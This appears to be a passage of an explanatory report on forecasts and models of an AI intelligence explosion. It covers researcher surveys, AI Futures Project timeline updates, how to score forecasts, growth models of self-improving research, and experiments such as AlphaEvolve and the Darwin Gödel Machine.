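Grace and colleagues asked about an intelligence explosion separately, so 2047 is not a forecast of one. The median respondent gave a 41–60 per cent chance that the argument for a tenfold speed-up within five years was broadly correct. The median chance given for explosive progress was 20 per cent two years after high-level machine intelligence and 80 per cent after thirty. For machines vastly better than humans, the figures were 10 and 60 per cent.

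Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, but their answers about whether an intelligence explosion would follow hardly changed.

### Later studies and the choice of respondents

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons behind such answers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of 182 invited researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits.

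The interviewer asked participants how they expected AI to accelerate AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and how much it worried them compared with other AI risks. The interview script describes an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, with "explosive growth" that eventually needs no human intervention. The paper's table of definitions, which participants also received, uses "exponential growth" instead. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the two descriptions conflict if the script means that each doubling takes less time than the last.

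Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews and mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants disagreed about dates.

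The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because ten participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, and seven because they had published on the subject. Someone can also consider a risk severe without thinking it likely. The study is more useful for showing what participants disagreed about, including whether machines could judge which research ideas are worth pursuing.

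In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This preference does not imply any particular date, since a researcher might want a slowdown because they think self-improving AI is close, or because even a small chance of it seems too dangerous.

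Survey results can depend as much on who responds as on what the questions are. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents to an earlier survey, by Müller and Bostrom, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. People who choose to work on general intelligence may well expect it sooner than other AI researchers do.

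*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The gap may exist because staff know the technology better or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

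The 2023 survey of AI researchers is less exposed to this problem because it drew on a broad list of published authors. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This suggests that the respondents were fairly representative, but the whole profession may still share a mistaken assumption.

### Forecasts with narrower milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones about the work of AI companies. Its best-known publication, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027.

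The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' most likely single year for the event. If the possible dates have a long tail into the future, the median, the year by which the event has an even chance of happening, is later than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that his co-authors' medians were later still. A critic who declares the forecast false in January 2028 would therefore be testing something the authors did not quite predict.

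The group has since revised its dates repeatedly. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

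The group originally based this forecast on time horizons, the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, by estimating how quickly the gain above normal speed doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. Three doublings would raise it to 4, which means working five times as fast. The forecaster still has to decide what speed-up would count as an automated coder.

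In November 2026, the group's forecasts changed much more sharply. The new milestone was the "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this will probably happen in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only an even chance of it before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

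Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This would be a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on inputs such as computing power.

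The 1.7 is consistent with raising 2 to the power of 0.8, but the same calculation gives only about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range. In one of its own calculations, the group assumes that AI had already provided that much acceleration in May.

A 1.7-fold speed-up so soon was unlikely under Lifland and colleagues' existing model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of one by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories in which the speed-up had occurred. In half of these, the superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027.

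This calculation is sensible if the model is right and the world is following one of its unusual paths. But an observation to which the model assigned such a low probability is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case its unusual paths may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

They also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extrapolates research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments. Others extrapolate from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, or from the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. The agreement gives these dates some support, but the methods rely on recent and overlapping evidence about a few companies. If that evidence exaggerates the acceleration, several of the forecasts will be too early.

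Press reports have given similar dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, as AI speeds up research and potentially creates a runaway loop. "As soon as" marks an early possible date, not the most likely one, and superintelligent AI is a different milestone from an automated AI researcher.

### How to score a forecast

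A simple way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a forecast of 65 per cent scores 0.12 and one of 35 per cent scores 0.42. If it does not, the scores are reversed. One outcome is not enough to tell which forecaster has better judgement, because even a good forecaster is sometimes unlucky.

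The milestones will also be hard to judge. A company will probably never have to choose between automated researchers and the best human team working without AI, so judges will have to infer which it would prefer. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, the 2027 forecast's condition will not be met, and the forecast's accuracy will remain unknown.

Intermediate predictions can let an observer notice that a forecast is failing before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for publishing a dated forecast but asks for a more precise one, with predictions about what should happen along the way.

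In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, which by the same arithmetic would put the takeoff between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

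The result depends on which predictions one counts. Second Thoughts objected that AI had increased research productivity by only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the better overall figure. The objection was fair, since research productivity drives the scenario's takeoff. A reply there pointed out that frontier companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven acceleration itself five months ahead of the scenario, if METR is right. The most important measure had gone from far behind schedule to ahead of it within a year, which also shows how uncertain the measurements are.

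### The record of past dates

Famous predictions have often been too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, though Vinge's window and Kurzweil's date of 2029 have not yet passed. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately collects "the loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

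Recent forecasts from larger groups have erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

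Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he still underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026.

AI researchers' forecasts were especially poor for mathematical discovery. In 2023, they expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey, conducted in late 2024, and Todd gives its median date for such a result as about 2054. Yet Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The large sample did not correct the error,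 because most respondents had made the same one.

This is a good reason to distrust late dates that rest only on expert opinion, but it does not establish that the new early dates are right. AI progress sped up during the period Todd examined, so forecasters who had extended the older, slower trend predicted too little progress. Forecasters who extend the latest acceleration will predict too much if it fades. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. They had underestimated AI's performance in tests much more than its economic effects, and replacing a company's researchers requires success outside tests.

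## Mathematical models of research that improves itself

The early dates in recent forecasts depend on AI continuing to speed up its own development. A survey cannot establish whether it will, but a mathematical model can be used to work out the conditions this would require. The models also distinguish the claim that research will become autonomous from the claim that it will become exponential, which people often confuse. Machines could do all the research while progress slows down, and people can keep progress exponential without machines as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

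### The Jones model and three cases

The economist Charles Jones published the usual starting point in 1995. His model has a stock of ideas, A, and an amount of research effort, L. Leaving out a constant that only sets the unit of time, new ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only 52 per cent more ideas per year. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6 and the number of researchers stays the same, doubling the stock of ideas cuts its percentage growth rate by 34 per cent.

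With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows for any β above zero. Jones argued that technology grew steadily because population growth kept supplying more researchers. For the stock of ideas, A, to grow at a constant rate, λ times the growth rate of researchers must equal β times the growth rate of A. If λ and β are equal and the number of researchers rises by 4 per cent a year, A also rises by 4 per cent a year, so research is exponential even though people do all of it.

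The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how recent economic work puts machines into this model. Let A be the computational efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers, so L is proportional to A. In suitable units, this gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β+λ).

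In this equation, machines do all the research. Whether growth speeds up or slows down still depends on whether λ is larger than β. The table takes β = 0.6 and starts A at 1. Its second column shows what a fixed number of people would achieve.

| Time | People only | Machines, λ = 0.4 | Machines, λ = 0.6 | Machines, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
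| 2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 3.3 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 27 | 4.6 million |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |
| 10 | 26 | 243 | 22,026 | – |

Research is equally autonomous in the following three cases, but it grows exponentially only when λ = 0.6. With λ = 0.4, the exponent is 0.8 and A = (1 + 0.2t)^5. Each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so growth is slower than exponential, although the machines still achieve far more than the people. With λ = 0.6, the exponent is 1 and A = e^t. With λ = 0.9, the exponent is 1.3, each doubling takes 19 per cent less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at about 3.3 time units.

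Growth is exactly exponential only if λ and β are equal, and nothing in the model makes them so. Growth can still be roughly exponential for a while if they differ slightly. With λ at 0.59 or 0.61, A would be about 19 or 21 after three time units instead of 20, and no real measurement of research could tell these apart. Over longer periods the difference matters, because the growth rate would keep falling in the first case, while in the second A would go to infinity at t = 100. Human decisions might also keep growth close to exponential. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that people might put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

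A becomes infinite in the last case because every improvement feeds back instantly. If each round of improvement instead takes one time unit and raises A by A^1.3, A is about 11 after three units and 250 million after ten. This growth is faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date.

Ord also points out that this models only a labour explosion, in which the number of human-quality researchers grows but they don't become cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound because machines could work on their own intelligence as well as their efficiency.

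### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The outcome depends on whether λ exceeds β, so the ratio λ/β is the number to measure. In a period of steady growth, it is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the three cases it is 0.67, 1 and 1.5.

The best-known evidence that β is above zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found that steady progress takes ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research that he uses to argue against the singularity comes from the same work.

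That fall took place over 43 years. If transistor numbers doubled every two years, they doubled between 21 and 22 times in that period, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In the machine version of the model, growth slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much. On these figures, λ/β was about 5 for chips. So the evidence shows convincingly that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder to find quickly enough to prevent an explosion. The chip industry lacked a mechanism by which doubling the number of transistors also doubled the research on them.

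For software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate of the ratio is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need. Eth and Davidson raise the estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out improvements in what systems can do. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which the machines in their scenario would not have. That range includes values above and below the threshold, so the data do not show whether the ratio exceeds it.

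Progress could still be fast by ordinary standards with a ratio below one. Suppose that AI software doubles in the first month after machines take over all AI research. With a ratio of 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold within a year, which most governments would find hard to keep up with. With a ratio of 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days.

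The estimates also come from human research, and many copies of one machine may get in each other's way more than people do, which would lower λ. A million copies would speed up research about 250,000-fold if λ were 0.9, but only 4,000-fold at 0.6 and 250-fold at 0.4. The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues that the returns to running agents in parallel are among the most sharply diminishing in AI. He finds that extra agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, where the gains may stop altogether, though he concedes that there is less experimental data than one would like. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise predicts that the more agents a company uses on a problem, the more they will repeat each other. Naam's broader point, that full autonomy does not eliminate diminishing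 returns, follows from the Jones model, in which β has the same effect whoever does the research.

### Feedback loops as products of elasticities

The Jones model has one kind of researcher and one kind of progress. Cunningham and colleagues extend it to companies in which people and machines share the work. They draw each quantity as a point, with arrows from inputs to outputs. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a 1 per cent change in the input.

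The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1 per cent more efficient algorithms make AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capable systems raise the rate of new algorithmic improvements by 0.8 per cent. The loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones, and if that elasticity is also 0.4, the total is 0.8. With outside inputs fixed, growth slows if the total is below one, is exponential if it equals one, and accelerates if it is above one. In the machine version of the Jones model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through artificial researchers is λ, so the total is 1 − β + λ, the exponent in the equation.

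To compare this condition with data, they rearrange it into a product of three factors that has to exceed one:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled as well, so this factor is about 1.
2. **The effect of capability on research effort.** Nobody has measured this directly, so they solve for the value it would need to have.
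3. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Using the exponential of the index, this factor is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives the threshold of 15 per cent per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

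The estimate of the actual effect is based on comparing Opus 4.8 with a system from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. At that time, nobody had clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of four is 1.09, so each point is estimated to raise productivity by 9 per cent.

Small changes to the inputs change both numbers substantially. A survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Even accurate reports would overstate the effect, since making staff more productive does not provide more chips for their experiments. By contrast, a newer estimate puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. With the other inputs unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent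 estimate. The average over 16 points also hides any recent increase. The calibration is good evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold by mid-2026, but weak evidence about how far below the threshold it was.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more pessimistic, calculating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the figures above, a shortfall that large would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, which is possible but at the low end of what workers report. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong.

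The model also shows how narrow skills could accelerate without broad ones. The feedback loop requires only the skills that help find better algorithms. Broad skills accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them, which might not happen if AI lacked the data to learn tasks that a computer cannot score.

For similar reasons, an acceleration may be temporary. Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks also applies within training. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive processes, the cost of training can never fall by more than half, and progress stalls unless AI begins to help with the other. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

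There are also economic loops, in which more capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the next systems more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson and three other economists, gives the general condition for a network of such loops to accelerate. In the calibration, the loop through AI capability contributes a little under 0.6 of the 1 needed for acceleration, so the economic loops would have to contribute the rest. Nobody has good estimates of their strength, and they are slower because companies have to raise money and build data centres. They also depend on politics. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

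### Burtsev's reproduction number

The elasticities leave out time: they give the strength of a loop but not how long each trip around it takes. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay. He borrows an idea from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. His reproduction number for AI research is

R = χa/σ.

Capability here means the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. The terms describe what follows from one small improvement in it:

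- **a, the recursive gain**, is how much the improvement would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way.
- **χ, the operational closure**, is the share of that gain, between zero and one, that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- **σ, the hardening rate**, is how much the same improvement lowers the productivity of further research by using up an easy discovery.

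Suppose an improvement could make later research 3 per cent more productive, half of this gain survives, and the remaining discoveries become 2 per cent harder to make. Then R is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. In the machine version of the Jones model, R is λ/β.

The closure term χ again separates autonomy from self-amplification. Closure can be near one in a laboratory where people check every result, if they do it quickly and well, and near zero in a fully autonomous laboratory if most of its results fail their tests.

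If a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, the lead grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above one and fades when R is below one. Hiring more people or buying more chips makes everything happen faster, but research also gets harder sooner, so the pace cancels out of R in the basic model.

This is why fast progress does not prove that R is above one. METR, for example, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report behind this estimate and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace fits an R of 0.7 as well as an R of 1.3. The higher value would be supported if each improvement added more to the next than the one before it did,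 after allowing for extra staff and chips.

Progress can also be fast without R being above one. Burtsev simulated a research programme that, without any feedback, reaches human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback, with R below one throughout, brings these dates forward by about 3 and 22 years. With a gain six times as strong, R rises to only about 1.06 and falls below one again well before human-level AI arrives, but the gap between the two milestones still shrinks from 72 years to about 12. Nobody has measured a or χ, so he chose the milestones and parameters for illustration. The results are not forecasts, but they show that a small, temporary rise of R above one can have lasting effects.

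The crossing may also be invisible at first, because the growth rate of a small lead passes smoothly through zero as R passes one. If improvements get harder to find at a rate of 50 per cent a year, a development cycle takes half a year, and R is 1.05, a lead would take about 35 years to double. In any real laboratory, other changes would completely hide such slow growth.

Once R is clearly above one, faster research makes a lead grow faster, but only up to a rate of ln R/τ, where τ is the length of the development cycle, because a lead can grow at most R-fold per cycle. With R = 1.2 and a half-year cycle, the limit is 0.36 per year. A lead then needs at least 1.9 years, or almost four cycles, to double, however many chips the company buys. Shortening the cycle to one month would cut this to about four months. The limit applies to the lead and not to total capability, which can rise faster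 for other reasons.

One could measure R more directly by having an improved AI research agent and its predecessor each run the same self-improvement process. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports such a test, but the result was inconclusive with three runs for each agent.

Measuring R in one company could also miss the effect of other companies. Suppose three companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.2 from improvements at each of the other two. An improvement that stays within one company fades. But for the group, the number is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so gains grow as they circulate. Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix to cover the general case. The network amplifies improvements if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one.

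In his simulations, an open network with 20 per cent less research effort than the reference case goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Closed laboratories at the reference effort take 6.1 years. Rival blocs with 20 per cent more effort than the reference case, but less sharing, reach human-level AI first and then need about 4.5 years. These figures again depend on invented parameters, but the general result does not. A regulator could find every company safely below one even though the industry as a whole is above it.

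### Computing power for experiments

Most of these models treat research as mainly thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments and other work. If automation increases the number of researchers a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays the same, most of the new researchers may have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

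Suppose that research effort in the Jones model combines thinking and experiments, and that a 1 per cent increase in thinking alone raises effort by s per cent, where s is between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of experiments, the feedback falls from λ to λs. In the explosive case, where λ was 0.9 and β was 0.6, growth slows down if s is below two-thirds. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, s equals the share of research spending that goes on thinking. An estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training AI systems. This is only a rough guide to s, but if s were a third, growth would slow down instead of exploding.

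The main reply is that the number of experiments would not stay fixed. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to A, the full feedback returns and the case is explosive again. Eth and Davidson add that machines could plan experiments more carefully and stop the failures early. They could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

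This reply depends on small experiments being informative enough. If the important experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs, and those runs always fill the available chips, better algorithms allow larger experiments but not more of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Their results were inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether the computing needed for experiments grows with the size of the systems that companies train.

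Other evidence suggests that scale does matter. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If algorithms improve mainly by making better use of large amounts of computing power, progress could stall when computing power stops growing. But researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they knew more chips were coming. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different methods.

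A company could settle much of this dispute by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra chips to others, then comparing what they discover, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the chips, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, but better informed than those of outsiders.

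Modellers assume fixed hardware to isolate the software loop, but the world's computing capacity for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This growth can keep progress going when the software loop is below the threshold, although the acceleration is then not self-sustaining in the strict sense.

### Retraining, data and evaluation

Training a leading system takes months, which limits how short the development cycle can be. Eth and Davidson answer that a company can spend part of each efficiency gain on speed. If training takes two months and becomes 30 times more efficient, the company can finish in 20 days and still give the new system ten times as much effective computing power. Improving a system's instructions, or the software around it, requires no long training run. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

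The calculation is right, but the process it describes cannot continue indefinitely. Ord thinks that every kind of loop has a minimum duration, from seconds for rewriting the software around a system to decades for a new way of making chips, and that the quickest loops affect only a small part of the whole process. He thinks growth could plausibly be exponential at the pace of human research, then faster than exponential as automation shortens the cycle. Once the cycle could shrink no further, growth would become exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally level off. On this view, autonomous research could well be exponential for a time, and the knife-edge would matter less, provided that each cycle improved the systems by a similar percentage.

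Data could be a separate limit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people count as algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out bad training text seems to bring only a one-time gain. Companies can produce exercises for the later stages of training more freely, and AI systems may learn to design them, but this works best where a computer can mark the answers. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed in every other area even with unlimited computing power, so the efficiency of AI could rise extremely fast while its judgement improved much more slowly.

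Someone also has to check whether an apparent improvement is real. If evaluation takes a fixed amount of human time, χ falls as machines produce more candidates, and R falls with it. Automatic tests avoid the delay but can overstate improvement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The strength of the loop depends less on this length than on how quickly it rises, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

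## Experiments in which machines modify and select machines

The mathematical models do not establish how strong the feedback loop is, so it has to be measured. Several research groups have built small versions of such a loop, in which a machine changes a program, a test scores the result, and the better versions become the starting point for more changes. There is much better evidence that these machines are beginning to evolve than that they are doing so autonomously, though enthusiasts claim both.

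A population evolves if its members vary, if offspring inherit the differences, and if some members leave more offspring because of those differences. Programs can do this as well as animals. But the standard is low. Dogs have evolved under human breeders for thousands of years, and nobody calls that autonomous, because the breeders decide which dogs have puppies. A useful checklist therefore has seven questions:

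1. **Variation.** What can change, and what produces the changes?
2. **Inheritance.** What do later versions keep from earlier ones?
3. **Selection.** What decides which versions have successors?
4. **Goal.** Who chose what counts as better?
5. **Test.** Who wrote the test, and can the system alter it?
6. **Resources.** Who supplies the computing power and the underlying AI model?
7. **Stopping point.** Who decides when the process ends?

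### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve a problem someone has set. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. A person writes a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with other programs as inspiration.
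3. A language model, an AI system trained to write text and code, proposes changes to the parent.
4. The evaluator scores the changed program.
5. The new program enters the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A method from 1969 needs 49, and nobody had found a better one of the same general kind for 56 years. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time.

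AlphaEvolve has variation, inheritance and selection. People supplied nearly everything else, including the goal, the evaluator, the computing power and the Gemini 2.0 models that proposed the changes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months setting the goal, which meant finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

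AlphaEvolve has helped speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important operation in that training 23 per cent faster, which cut training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, so improvements to Gemini can in turn improve AlphaEvolve. But people chose which operation to improve, and each cycle required a new generation of models. A later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the company now regularly uses the system in designing its AI chips.

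The best evidence on whether gains level off comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. The usual pattern was "jackpot-then-flat", and most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. On programming tasks, the typical run found its best program about halfway through. The median line of descent from the starting program to the best one was only six steps on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks.

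About 30 per cent of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, so a good part of this evolution repeated earlier work. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to help. A run of a hundred rounds is short, however, so a plateau at the end does not show that the systems had reached their limit.

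### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

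The process starts with one coding agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its test performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then takes coding tests. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

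Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some new features were better tools, such as one that edits a passage without replacing the whole file. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt. Repeated attempts use more computing power per task, so part of the gain may come from extra computation rather than a more efficient design.

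The full system outperformed two comparison runs. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so the agent making the changes never improved, and scores rose early but soon tapered off. The second had no archive and always modified the latest working version, and a single bad change made later progress harder. The full system's archive seems to have mattered, since the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

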